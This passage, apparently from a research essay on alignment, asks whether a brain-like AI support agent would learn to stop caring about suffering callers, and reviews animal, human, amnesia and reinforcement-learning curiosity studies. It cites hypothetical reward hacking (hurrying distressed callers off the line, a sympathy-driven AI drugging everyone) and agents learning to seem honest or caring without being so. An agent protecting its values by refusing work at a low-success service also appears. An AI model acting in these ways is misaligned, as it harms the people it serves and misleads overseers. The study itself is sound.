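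However, more exposures bring more chances of bad luck. If the agent gives up for good the first time V drops below zero, an unlucky run will almost certainly make it quit within a thousand calls, even at p = 0.5. A learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes this very unlikely, but V would then take 81 updates instead of eight to turn negative after the move to the harder service.

The choice of 3 for relief also matters. If relief only cancelled the −1 from attending, it would be worth 1, and the expected reward for attending would be −1 + p. That is never above zero, so the agent would have no reason to attend when it could look away and get zero. Byrnes observes that people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than they did at the start. He attributes this improvement to Approval Reward, which would have to account for much of the 3.

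### What keeps an agent from looking away

Approval Reward is the main counterforce Byrnes names. It is pleasant to be seen as compassionate, and also to imagine being seen that way. In *Social drives 2*, he guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day. In the worked example, suppose attending earned 0.5 in approval whether or not the help worked. At p = 0.2, attending would then be worth +0.1 instead of −0.4, so on average the agent would keep attending.

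Approval does not reliably support care, though. It can fail to register in the same five ways as sympathy. It also rewards appearances, and Byrnes suspects in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. An agent could likewise learn to sound moved while doing little to help.

Approval can even encourage looking away. *Social drives 1* discusses the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a joking name for the tendency to blame anyone who touches a problem without fully solving it. As Byrnes explains it, people judge Alice's sympathy by how she behaves when she meets Bob in distress. If she never knew about Bob, they learn nothing about her sympathy. So an agent that looks away early enough risks little disapproval.

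It is also unclear how well approval works when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks it still has some effect in the short term, because even an action that nobody will discover resembles earlier actions that people did discover. In the longer term, he believes pride in one's own virtues can survive even an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically.

Involuntary attention is the other main counterforce. *Valence & Beliefs* describes a parent whose child has missed curfew and who keeps imagining injuries, arrests and murders. The parent hates these thoughts, but anxiety keeps the parent's attention on them. In the worked example, involuntary attention could make the agent attend even when V was negative, giving it a chance to discover that conditions had improved.

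Anxiety could also make looking away less attractive. If the thought of the widower still gave the agent −0.5 after it turned away, attending to him at −0.4 would be the better choice. Byrnes mentions love and an innate drive to think about other people as other forces against looking away. Studies of people who meet suffering every day could measure how strong these forces are together.

### Whether to freeze what the agent has learned

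A designer could prevent the decline in the worked example by freezing V at +0.5. Byrnes thinks any such choice leads to the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" he describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

If the learned reactions keep updating, the agent gets better at earning reward, including in ways the designer never intended. A support agent rewarded when distress disappears might learn to hurry callers off the line, because it can't hear them crying once the call ends. In Byrnes's more extreme example, a powerful AI driven by Sympathy Reward alone straps everyone to tables on heroin drips.

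If the updates stop, it can become unclear what the agent's reactions apply to as its understanding of the world changes. Suppose a frozen agent values replying to people in distress, and then most messages start to come from programs that write on people's behalf. The agent has to decide whether to value replying to these messages too. People can consult their social instincts again when they face a new kind of case, but Byrnes suggests in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a frozen agent might form a preference almost at random, or develop new concepts that it is indifferent to. It could then stop caring without any long exposure to suffering.

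Byrnes has in mind an agent whose reactions freeze while its knowledge keeps growing. In a language model with frozen weights, the weights stop learning both reactions and knowledge, and he argues separately that such a model can't imitate a long period of learning. Its weights hold no estimate that falls with each failed call, so the worked example doesn't apply to it directly.

Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma hard to accept. If he has to choose, he leans towards continued updating, because people already live that way. He also hopes that a capable agent would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. People sometimes do this by avoiding things that would change them. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. A caring agent might similarly protect its disposition to care by refusing to work at a service where help rarely succeeds,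 but then the people who used that service would get no help from it.

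## Studies of people and animals repeatedly exposed to suffering

Brains never stop learning, so people and animals are the closest real counterparts to a brain-like agent. Researchers have exposed rats to other rats' pain and people to stories of hardship, and they have compared health workers with people who never treat patients. Few studies measured whether exposure changed willingness to help. Most measured freezing behavior, ratings or brain signals, so their results are indirect evidence about care even in people, and only an analogy for AI.

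### Rats that stop reacting to another rat's pain

In Church (1959), *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, rats that had learned to press a lever for food stopped pressing when a rat in the next cage received an electric shock, as Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* describes. At first, any such pause soon wore off. Church then gave some rats six one-second shocks, each after the neighbour had been shocked for 30 seconds. Afterwards, these rats pressed far less when a neighbour was in pain. This reaction also faded, but it was still measurable after 10 days. Rats that received shocks unconnected with a neighbour's pain showed a smaller drop, and rats that received no shocks showed none.

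The early fading looks like habituation. The later fading was probably extinction, the loss of a learned reaction to a signal when the signal stops predicting what it used to. The rats had learned that a neighbour's pain meant pain for them, and they stopped reacting once this was no longer true. Both kinds of fading could happen even if the rat had never cared about its neighbour. The two experiments in *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* (1980) supported sensitisation and conditioning as explanations for the pause in pressing, and gave no clear evidence of concern.

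Rats freeze more at another rat's distress if they have been shocked themselves, according to *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*. In *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain*, Carrillo, Migliorati and colleagues (2015) therefore gave eight observer rats a few mild shocks to get a strong initial reaction, then tested whether it lasted. In each of six sessions, every observer watched a cage-mate receive five stronger shocks on the other side of a barred partition. In the first three sessions, observers froze more once the shocks began, but from the fourth session on they did not.

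But the observers still reacted in ways that measuring only freezing would have missed. In every session, they spent more time near the partition once the shocks began. They also started to yawn, which rats sometimes do under stress. No observer yawned in the first session, but more than 70% did in each of the last two. They yawned mainly during the shock period, and a drug that blocks stress hormone production reduced the yawning.

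The cage-mates' behaviour changed too. From the second session, they were already freezing before the first shock, so the observers could learn little from their freezing about when a shock had come. By the end, the observers had also watched 30 shocks without receiving any themselves during the tests. *Similar levels of emotional contagion in male and female rats* suggests that rats may use another rat's distress mainly as information about danger to themselves. If so, the observers may simply have learned that they were safe.

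A better test of care would require the rat to give something up. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes one in which rats chose between two levers. Both gave food, but one also shocked another rat. The rats used the harmful lever less, but their reluctance weakened when it gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. Researchers could run this test before and after a rat spends a week watching others get shocked, to see whether exposure changes how much food it will give up to spare another rat.

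### Four weeks of stories about hardship

The closest thing to a direct test of care habituation in people came from a meditation trial. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021), 57 adults listened to 24 true stories about people such as orphans, cancer patients and homeless veterans. After a reminder of each story, participants could give up to $100 of their study earnings to a charity that helped the person. They repeated the test four weeks later.

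In between, everyone was asked to listen to one story a day, drawn from 12 of the 24. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- 18 people only listened and answered a factual question.
- 18 people did the same after using a nasal spray. The researchers told them it contained oxytocin, a hormone that would make them more compassionate, but it was salt water.
- 21 people meditated on compassion for about 20 minutes a day, with the day's story as part of the session.

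Donations from the people who only listened fell by 0.67 standard deviations, and their combined score for feelings and judgements, such as tenderness and blame, fell by 0.53. The researchers had not expected this decline. Participants across the trial answered 98% of the daily questions correctly, so the decline probably wasn't due to people ignoring the stories.

The spray group heard the same kind of stories on about as many days, yet neither measure changed significantly. With only 18 people, the trial can't rule out a moderate decline in their donations. Still, if the difference between these groups is real, exposure alone doesn't explain the listeners' decline. Expectations may have contributed, since the listeners expected a smaller increase in their compassion than the other groups did. However, people who believe they have taken a compassion hormone may also try to act more compassionately.

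The meditation group's feelings score rose by 0.61 standard deviations, but its donations did not change significantly. The change in its donations was $8.17 higher than the change in the listeners' donations, so meditation may have kept donations from falling without increasing them.

The trial had no group that went four weeks without stories, so the listeners' decline is harder to interpret. People might give less the second time a researcher asks, whatever they heard in between. One could check this by comparing donations for the 12 stories each person heard at home with donations for the 12 they didn't. If donations fell equally for both, either the effect had spread to suffering in general or people were tired of giving. A group with no daily stories would separate those two possibilities.

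The brain scans only loosely matched the decline. The listeners' brain responses to the stories weakened in several regions, including the insula, which is active when people feel pain or see others in pain. Ashar and colleagues could not confirm that meditation prevented this weakening.

Responses to others' pain can weaken somewhat within a single scanning session, but this is ordinary habituation rather than care habituation. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015) showed 62 people pictures of hands, some under painful pressure, over 128 trials. *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus* (2026) reports that responses in the right insula declined as the painful pictures were repeated.

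### Turning feelings down before being asked to help

People might also feel less to avoid the expense of helping. Cameron and Payne proposed this in 2011 to explain "compassion collapse", in which people feel less for many victims than for one. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) describes Cameron and Payne's first experiment, in which 120 participants read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Participants who knew that the researchers would later ask them for a donation amount reported more compassion for one child than for eight. The others reported more compassion for eight than for one. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress compassion when they expect it to be expensive.

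Hagman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and did not find this pattern. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a donation request. They also felt worse after seeing eight. The original compassion scale included a question about whether giving money was appropriate, which could have made everyone think about donating. Moving that question to the start or end of the scale did not reproduce the collapse in compassion.

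The larger study is strong evidence against the 2011 result, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it. Compassion didn't collapse in the larger study, so it couldn't test whether a motive explains such a collapse. Hagman and colleagues also repeated only one of the three studies in the 2011 paper. Both experiments varied how many victims people saw at once, whereas care habituation depends on how many they have met before.

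*From disconnection to compassion* (2025) provides more direct evidence that people turn their attention away from suffering to feel better. Participants met an actor face to face, and some turned their attention to their own experiences or to unrelated concerns, which eased their anguish. That relief is the motive for learned avoidance that Byrnes's theory predicts. The finding doesn't show whether people turn away more after repeated encounters.

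### What years of patient care change

In 2007, Cheng and colleagues showed videos of needles entering different parts of the body to acupuncturists, who regularly cause small amounts of pain in their work, and to people with no such experience. Discover's *Doctors repress their responses to their patients' pain* reports that the study included 14 acupuncturists with at least two years' experience. They rated the patients' pain at about 3 out of 10, while the comparison group rated it at about 7, according to HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*. The comparison group's brain scans showed activity in regions that respond to pain, while the acupuncturists' scans showed activity in regions linked to self-control and to telling oneself apart from others.

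Such scans are too slow to show when the two groups' responses diverge, so Decety, Yang and Cheng (*Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, 2010) recorded electrical brain activity in 15 physicians and 15 other people of similar age and education. Both groups saw pictures of a needle pricking someone or a cotton bud touching them. The comparison group's responses to the two kinds of picture differed after about a tenth of a second and again after a little over a third of a second, but the physicians' responses showed neither difference.

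The physicians could still tell which pictures showed pain. On a questionnaire, they scored 20.9 for empathic concern, almost the same as the other group's 21.3. But they rated the pain at 3.3 out of 10, while the other group rated it at 6.6.

Decety and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the physicians had learned to regulate their reactions. They suggest that this regulation begins very early in the response and leaves a physician with more attention for the patient. However, habituation could also explain the missing response, and people who react less to needles may be more likely to become physicians. The physicians may also have judged correctly that a small needle doesn't hurt much. The researchers didn't measure how well the physicians treated patients.

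If exposure dulls care in general, carers should also react less outside work. Cheng, Chen and Decety (2017), in *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns*, tested this with 100 female nurses with between a few months and almost 30 years of hospital experience. The nurses saw a photo of a hospital or a home, followed by pictures of injured hands and feet. The researchers asked them to imagine the same person, such as a friend or relative, in pain in each place.

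Nurses with longer service rated the pain as less negative in the hospital setting, with a correlation of 0.31. At home, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference seemed tied to the workplace. The longer-serving nurses also reported less depersonalisation, a form of burnout in which carers treat patients impersonally. These results don't suggest that nurses become callous with time, although those who burned out may have left nursing before anyone could test them.

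Experience explained less than a tenth of the variation in the hospital ratings. It was also so closely correlated with age (0.95) that their effects are hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of similar pictures did not change with age, which makes age a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### The dispute over medical students

Studies that follow students through training can avoid some of these problems. In 2009, Hojat and colleagues reported that medical students' scores on an empathy questionnaire fell in the third year, when students typically begin working with patients. In 2010, Colliver and colleagues replied that such reports were greatly exaggerated. They argued that the average drop was very small and that too few students had answered the surveys. They also doubted that students' ratings of their own empathy reveal much about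 how they treat patients.

*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* found that more senior medical students rated other people's pain lower. But the trend came largely from new students, who gave higher ratings than everyone else. The senior students' ratings were no different from those of people without medical training. New students may be especially alert to signs of illness, in which case the decline could be a return to normal.

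Even so, brain responses in regions linked to empathy followed pain ratings less closely in experienced students than in people without medical training. People can therefore give similar ratings while processing pain differently, just as two copies of a support agent could give similar replies while having different weights.

The relevant measure of care is how well the same student looks after a patient in the fourth year compared with the first. If students' questionnaire scores fell while they treated patients better, the lower scores would be a poor reason to worry.

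### Telling habituation, regulation and avoidance apart

Suppose a nurse reacts less to a patient's pain than she did ten years ago. She may have habituated, she may be regulating her reaction so that she can work, or she may have learned to avoid attending to pain. Each explanation leads to different predictions, and no single study has tested them all:

| Test | Habituation | Regulation | Avoidance |
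|---|---|---|---|
| Make her attend closely to the patient | Reaction stays weak | Reaction stays weak | Reaction returns |
| Ask her to stop holding her feelings back | Reaction stays weak | Reaction returns | Little change unless she also attends |
| Give her an easy way to leave | Little change | She stays to help | She leaves more often |
| Measure the help she gives | It may decline | It holds up or improves | It declines when she can choose whom to see |

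The second test could fail if regulation has become automatic. Decety and colleagues found a difference between physicians and others within a fraction of a second, and a nurse might be unable to switch off regulation that acts so early. She might also do more than one of these things at once.

Researchers have run a version of the third test on rats. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which they trapped a rat in a restrainer and gave its cage-mate the chance to open the door. Free rats that could retreat to a dark room took longer to release the trapped rat than those that couldn't. An exit can therefore delay help, but to show learned avoidance, researchers would have to find that rats use the exit more after repeated exposure.

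Regulating their emotions is compatible with care only if people can calm themselves without losing concern for others. *Facing others' misfortune* describes an experiment by Lamm and colleagues in which participants watched faces in pain and believed the pain came from a medical treatment. Those who thought the treatment had failed felt more distress than those who thought it had worked, but the two groups reported similar concern. The article's own data are less encouraging, because concern and distress were related to emotion regulation in the same way.

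Most of the studies of carers can't separate the three explanations, because they compare different people at one point in time. A stronger study would follow the same carers from their first day at work, apply the tests in the table each year, and compare them with people whose work is equally repetitive but exposes them to less suffering. Where possible, researchers should assign the two kinds of work at random, as Ashar and colleagues did with their daily tasks. Otherwise, people who find suffering hard to bear may choose the work that exposes them to less of it.

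### Whether rest or rotation restores concern

If a carer has only habituated, time away should restore at least part of the reaction. Carrillo and colleagues gave their rats two days off before the fifth session, but the rats' freezing did not return. In a separate pilot experiment, longer breaks between sessions did not prevent the decline, and neither did changing the test chamber, using two cage-mates or giving observers a reminder shock. In that species and setting, the change lasted through at least a week of rest. But the experiments measured freezing, which might be a sign that the rats feared for themselves.

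None of the human studies described here tested carers before and after a holiday or a move to another ward, so how rest or rotation affects their concern remains an open question. Ashar and colleagues measured the listeners' decline after four weeks of stories but did not test whether it disappeared after a month without stories.

Because the nurses' milder ratings were tied to the hospital, rotating them to a new setting might bring back a stronger reaction even without a rest. That would not necessarily improve their care. If they had been regulating their feelings usefully, they might have to relearn how in the new setting.

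Rest may do little for a carer who avoids suffering because they have learned that helping rarely works. Like the agent that stopped attending in the worked example, they need to find out that helping sometimes works. Researchers could randomly give some carers a month off and others a month on a ward where treatment usually succeeds. The month off should help more if habituation is the main cause of their reduced care, and the month on the ward should help more if avoidance is.

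A resting brain keeps changing, so switching off a brain-like AI agent for a month would not be the same as giving a carer a month off unless the agent's design included some form of recovery.

### Learning can also strengthen concern

Training can change how people respond to suffering, and the effect depends on the kind of training. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* describes a study in which Klimecki, Singer and colleagues compared 25 women who took two courses with 28 who trained their memory instead. The first course trained empathy, meaning sharing another person's feelings. Afterwards, the women felt worse than before when they watched videos of people suffering. The second course trained compassion, a warm wish for the other person's well-being. It increased the women's positive feelings and reduced the earlier rise in negative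 ones.

Each course lasted a day, with practice at home. Every woman in the first group took the empathy course first, so some of the later improvement may have come from time or familiarity. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and the amount of practice wasn't clearly related to the results. Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that feeling another's pain more strongly and feeling more warmly towards them are separate changes. A carer who had only the empathy training might have more reason to look away.

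Lasting effects of long practice are harder to establish. Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, found that responses to sounds of distress during compassion meditation varied with people's meditation experience. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, early research often compared novices with Buddhist monks and other long-term meditators. Practice may have changed the experts, or unusually compassionate people may have taken up meditation. Trials that assign training at random avoid this problem. One such trial, reported in *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, found modest gains of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations in compassion towards others.

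Other people's reactions can also change one's own. In 2016, Hein and colleagues showed that people's experiences with others can change how they respond when those others are in pain. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, tested whether watching someone else react is enough to change a person's response. In their brain-scanning study, 52 women watched videos of people receiving painful electric shocks and rated how bad they felt themselves, from 0 to 100. They then saw ratings that supposedly came from another viewer, but an algorithm had set these consistently higher than the participant's own in one group and consistently lower in the other.

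Participants predicted each of the other viewer's ratings before seeing it. The researchers modelled these predictions with the same kind of rule that updated V in the example of the agent that learned to look away. The error is the observed rating minus the predicted one, so if a participant predicts 60 and sees 40, a learning rate of 0.25 makes her next prediction 55. In the model, her own empathy rating also shifts in proportion to a running total of past errors, with recent errors counting most. In the group that saw high ratings, participants' own ratings were affected by errors where the other viewer felt worse than expected, and in the group that saw low ratings, by errors where the viewer felt less than expected.

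Both groups saw people in pain, but their ratings moved in opposite directions. The changes remained when participants watched new people in pain and no longer saw anyone else's ratings. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that a wish to conform or look good explained the shift. They replicated the behavioural results in two further studies. The model captured the general trend but explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in individual participants' ratings.

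Willingness to help did not follow the empathy ratings exactly. Participants who saw strong reactions increased the time they offered from 20.8 minutes to 26.1. Those who saw weak reactions reported feeling less empathy, but the time they offered did not fall significantly. In both groups, people whose empathy ratings rose more tended to increase their offers more. It is unclear whether any of these changes would last a week or persist over a career.

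A brain that keeps learning can become more or less responsive to suffering, and the number of exposures doesn't determine which. The stories in Ashar's trial had different effects depending on what people did while listening and perhaps on what they expected. The videos in Zhou's study had opposite effects depending on how another viewer seemed to react. If a brain-like support agent learned in a similar way, its designers could not predict the direction of change just from knowing that its weights keep updating. They would also need to know whether its help usually worked, what its training rewarded and how the agents around it treated the people who wrote in.

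## Amnesia: what emotional learning survives when episodes are forgotten

Suppose the brain-like support agent also keeps a log of its calls and becomes less responsive to bereaved callers. Its operator might delete the log, hoping to restore the agent's earlier care. The closest human test of whether this would work comes from people with severe amnesia, who lose their record of recent events while other parts of their brains keep learning.

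Many people with amnesia have damage to the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that people need to form lasting memories of events and facts. Someone with damage on both sides may talk normally but forget the conversation within minutes.

### Claparède's pin

The best-known case is an early twentieth-century anecdote about Édouard Claparède, a Swiss neurologist who shook hands with an amnesic woman while hiding a pin between his fingers. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the prick. In *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, she refused his hand the next day and couldn't recall why.

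The story is weak evidence. The woman may have been wary of handshakes in general, and Claparède could have checked by having a colleague without a pin offer to shake her hand too. She also learned to protect herself, which has little to do with concern for others.

### Reactions without facts, and facts without reactions

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, ran a controlled test of the same kind of learning. They paired certain sights and sounds with a stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction by itself. Most people soon react to the sight or sound alone, which is called conditioning. They also learn, as a fact, which sights and sounds came with the stimulus.

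The experiment compared three patients. One had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and developed the reaction but didn't learn the facts. Another had damage to the amygdala, a nearby structure involved in learning fear, and learned the facts but didn't develop the reaction. The third had damage to both structures and did neither.

The two kinds of learning must depend on at least partly different machinery, because the amygdala patient remembered the facts but failed at the conditioning, while the hippocampal patient did the reverse. The hippocampal patient's results alone could have meant that conditioning is just easier than remembering facts, and so possible even with a weak memory. A few patients are enough to show that the machinery differs, but one person per type of damage can't show how often the pattern occurs.

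If a brain-like agent stored events in a log and learned reactions in its weights, its operator could erase either one and keep the other. If the operator deleted the log, the agent would still turn away from bereaved callers but have no record of why. If the operator instead kept the log and restored the agent's earlier weights, the agent could look up a month of failed calls but would lack the reluctance they had taught it, at least until it trained on the log again.

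### Likes and dislikes that outlast the story

A judgement about another person is closer to care than a conditioned reaction is. *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (Johnson, Kim and Risse, 1985) examined such judgements in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men and heard an invented life story for each, one portraying him as good and the other as bad. About 20 days later, they recalled almost nothing of the stories, yet 78% preferred the good man, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

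Their impressions were less extreme than those of people without the syndrome. The missing memories may explain the difference, since someone who can recall a man's misdeeds has more reason to condemn him. But Labudda, Todorovski and colleagues (2008) found in *Judgment and memory performance for emotional stimuli* that Korsakoff patients also make errors in emotional judgement, misclassifying neutral material.

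In the other experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the same patients heard unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later, they were much worse than the comparison groups at recognising the melodies, but hearing them had increased their liking for them just as much. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing mere exposure, because nothing pleasant or painful accompanied the melodies. The effect didn't depend on recognising what had caused it. However, exposure strengthened the patients' reaction, whereas care habituation would require it to weaken.

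In *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*, Todorov and Olson (2008) looked for where the brain stores such impressions by pairing faces with descriptions of good or bad behaviour. A patient with hippocampal damage learned to judge the faces much as healthy people did. Two others, whose damage extended into the left amygdala and the front tip of the temporal lobe, learned little. All three still rated trustworthy-looking faces more positively, so the two who learned little could still judge a face by its appearance but had trouble attaching a new impression to it.

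A larger experiment found a similar pattern in dementia. In *Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients* (2012), Blessing, Keil and colleagues gave life stories for three male faces to 16 patients, most of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and 12 healthy people of similar age. After 190 minutes, the healthy group recalled an average of 8.5 details and the patients recalled none. When the patients tried to pick the familiar face from each of three pairs, they got an average of 1.63 right, close to the 1.5 expected from guessing. Yet their ratings of the faces had moved in the direction of the stories. In an earlier experiment, the same team could still detect such changes after 22 hours.

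Not all emotional learning survives, though. Blessing and colleagues also describe work by Hamann and colleagues, who paired a green rectangle with a loud noise for 10 Alzheimer's patients. The patients' skin reacted no more to the green rectangle than to a red one that was never paired with the noise. Alzheimer's damages much more than the hippocampus, so this result may reflect damage to the brain structures needed to learn fear.

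These lasting impressions resemble the friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's theory. If repeated failed calls had taught a brain-like agent to see bereaved callers as enemies, deleting its record of the calls might not change that view.

### Sadness after the film is forgotten

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) tested whether a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*. Five patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain watched film clips of loss and death in one experiment and funny clips in a second. The patients and five healthy people rated their feelings before the clips and immediately afterwards (National Geographic, *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*). They took a memory test five to ten minutes later, then rated their feelings again, and once more after about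 half an hour.

The healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, but all five patients still felt the emotion after they had forgotten most of the facts. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips. Later she couldn't remember a single detail of them, yet she stayed sad for well over half an hour. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that Feinstein drew a lesson for nursing homes, where neglect by staff may leave residents sad and lonely even when they can't remember it.

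Sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein suggests that people who don't know why they are sad can't deal with the feeling. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, told National Geographic that the researchers could have tested this by giving the patients a reason for their sadness.

This experiment is often grouped with the others, but it measured a lingering mood. A mood may fade without the person learning anything, much as the charge on the capacitor in the habituating circuit drains away by itself. The study shows that an event's emotional effect can continue after the event is forgotten, but it doesn't show a lasting change in how the patients would react to the next sad film.

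### What amnesia does to empathy

The most relevant experiment measured concern for other people directly. Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013), in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, gave empathy questionnaires to three of the patients Feinstein had studied. Two of them, a woman and a man, also took part in further tests. They listened to a recording in which a man chats about his day and then reveals that it is the anniversary of his son's death. On another occasion, they read a note from a supposed opponent in a money game who had just learned of a potentially fatal skin cancer, and then divided $10 between themselves and that opponent. For comparison, they also heard an everyday conversation and read a note about errands.

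The table shows each change in feeling on a five-point scale, minus the change after the neutral recording or note. The averages for healthy participants come from two people for the recording and seven for the note.

| Measure | Woman with amnesia | Man with amnesia | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy after the recording | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Sadness after the recording | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
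| Empathy after the cancer note | 0 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Sadness after the cancer note | −1.0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Gift after the neutral note | $4 | $6 | $4.14 |
| Gift after the cancer note | $4 | $6 | $5.71 |

The grieving father made both patients sadder but no more sympathetic, and neither gave more to the opponent with cancer. They weren't stingy, though, and the man gave $6 both times, more than the healthy group's average even after the cancer note.

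Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the patients rated their feelings immediately after hearing or reading about the misfortune. Beadle and colleagues propose that the hippocampus also helps a person combine information during an encounter, such as who is suffering and why. If so, amnesia is a poor model of a memory reset, because besides removing old episodes it may damage the patient's ability to respond to someone in the moment, which deleting a log would not do.

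The questionnaire results fit this idea only loosely. All three patients scored lower than their healthy counterparts on taking another's perspective, averaging 14.7 out of 28 compared with 22. But those three healthy people scored unusually high, and two of the patients were close to the published average for young adults. The two groups did not differ significantly on a compassion scale.

*EEG and fMRI evidence for autobiographical memory reactivation in empathy*, however, sums up the few studies of amnesia as showing that patients' ability to work out what others think and feel is intact or only slightly impaired. It adds that patients may still draw on memories from long before their injury.

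Isolation in the years after the injury could also explain some of the loss of empathy. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reports that these patients make few close new friends and have smaller social networks, and the patients Beadle and colleagues tested had lived with amnesia for 9 to 16 years. Patients with hippocampal damage don't seem to lack emotion in general. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-injury studies, describes hippocampal patients whose relatives found them more emotional and more socially anxious after their illness.

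### What this implies for agents whose weights learn

The studies of conditioning and impressions support the narrow conclusion that a brain-like agent can lose its record of events and still keep what those events taught it. Deleting the agent's log may therefore not restore its care. The operator would have to reset every store that dampens the agent's response to suffering, including the weights.

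Deleting the log might even make recovery harder. Claparède's patient couldn't remember the pin hidden in his hand, so she couldn't reassure herself that he was unlikely to repeat the trick. Without the log, neither an agent nor its operator could check whether the calls that had discouraged the agent were typical. This is a guess from the human cases, and nobody in these studies tested whether recovering a lost memory would have helped.

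Among the forms of decline, learned avoidance is closest to what amnesia researchers have studied, through a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Over many draws, most people learn to avoid the bad decks, much as the agent in the earlier worked example learned from failed calls that attending wasn't worthwhile. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, conclude from a review that such learning can survive profound amnesia, "at least in some neurological patients". But Beadle and colleagues cite work from their own laboratory in which hippocampal amnesia impaired decision-making. An agent that lost its log might therefore lose some of its avoidance too, depending on how much the avoidance relied on remembered calls.

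None of these experiments exposed patients to a long series of suffering people. The effects that survived were new fears, moods and opinions about strangers, not the weakening of existing reactions. A learned decline in concern might survive too, but it could depend on remembering that one has heard many such stories.

Researchers could find out by repeating Ashar's trial of daily hardship stories with amnesic patients. If the patients' donations fell although they recalled none of the stories, the stories' effect must have been stored outside episodic memory. The results of Beadle and colleagues suggest that another's misfortune may not raise these patients' concern in the first place, in which case repetition couldn't reduce it. The trial would therefore need patients who still respond to the first story, and its organisers would have to watch for distress that the patients couldn't explain.

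### Why the analogy fails for frozen weights

Claparède's patient could keep her fear because part of her brain kept learning after her memory for events had failed. A language model with frozen weights has no part that keeps learning in this way. Its weights are more like what patients with amnesia still know from before their amnesia began.

After a context reset, such a model most resembles the patient with damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala, who learned neither the facts nor the reaction. If the model then answered the widower coldly in a new session, the coldness could not come from a hidden reaction, like the woman's fear of the handshake, that it had learned in the cleared conversations.

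## Experiments on artificial agents whose weights keep changing

An agent whose weights keep changing could carry a hidden reaction like that from one session to the next. Engineers have deliberately built agents that become less curious about whatever they see often. Every part of these agents can be inspected, so researchers can see how a motive wears off. Researchers who experiment on care have mostly studied how to create it, and much less often whether it lasts.

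### Curiosity that wears off

An agent learning to play a video game may wander for a long time without scoring a point, and until it scores it has little to learn from. One remedy is to pay it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built such a bonus from two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each scene x into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network looks at the same scene and learns to guess those numbers. The bonus is the squared error of its guess, f̂(x):

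bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn about each scene. The more often the agent visits a scene, the better the predictor guesses its numbers and the less reward the agent gets there.

Burda and colleagues tried the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In one experiment, the bonus was the agent's only reward. The agent still found more than half of the rooms, and it scored points because it needed objects such as keys to reach new rooms. But its scores were not consistently high, because it had no reason to keep doing the same things once they became repetitive.

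The agent could still pick up a key, but doing so no longer paid. Unlike in Byrnes's theory, learning here changes the reward itself.

The bonus has some of the marks of habituation. It declines with repetition, and the decline is partly specific, since a new room still produces a large bonus. But it does not recover with rest, because the predictor's weights stay the same while the agent is switched off. An old room could become rewarding again only if training on other rooms made the predictor forget it. The speed of the decline is hard to predict because, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes, it depends on how the network happens to learn. Engineers want the bonus for familiar scenes to fade, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls it a serious drawback that the whole signal eventually disappears.

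### The part a reset restores

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, kept the bonus alive by multiplying two kinds of novelty:

bonus = (1 / √n) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

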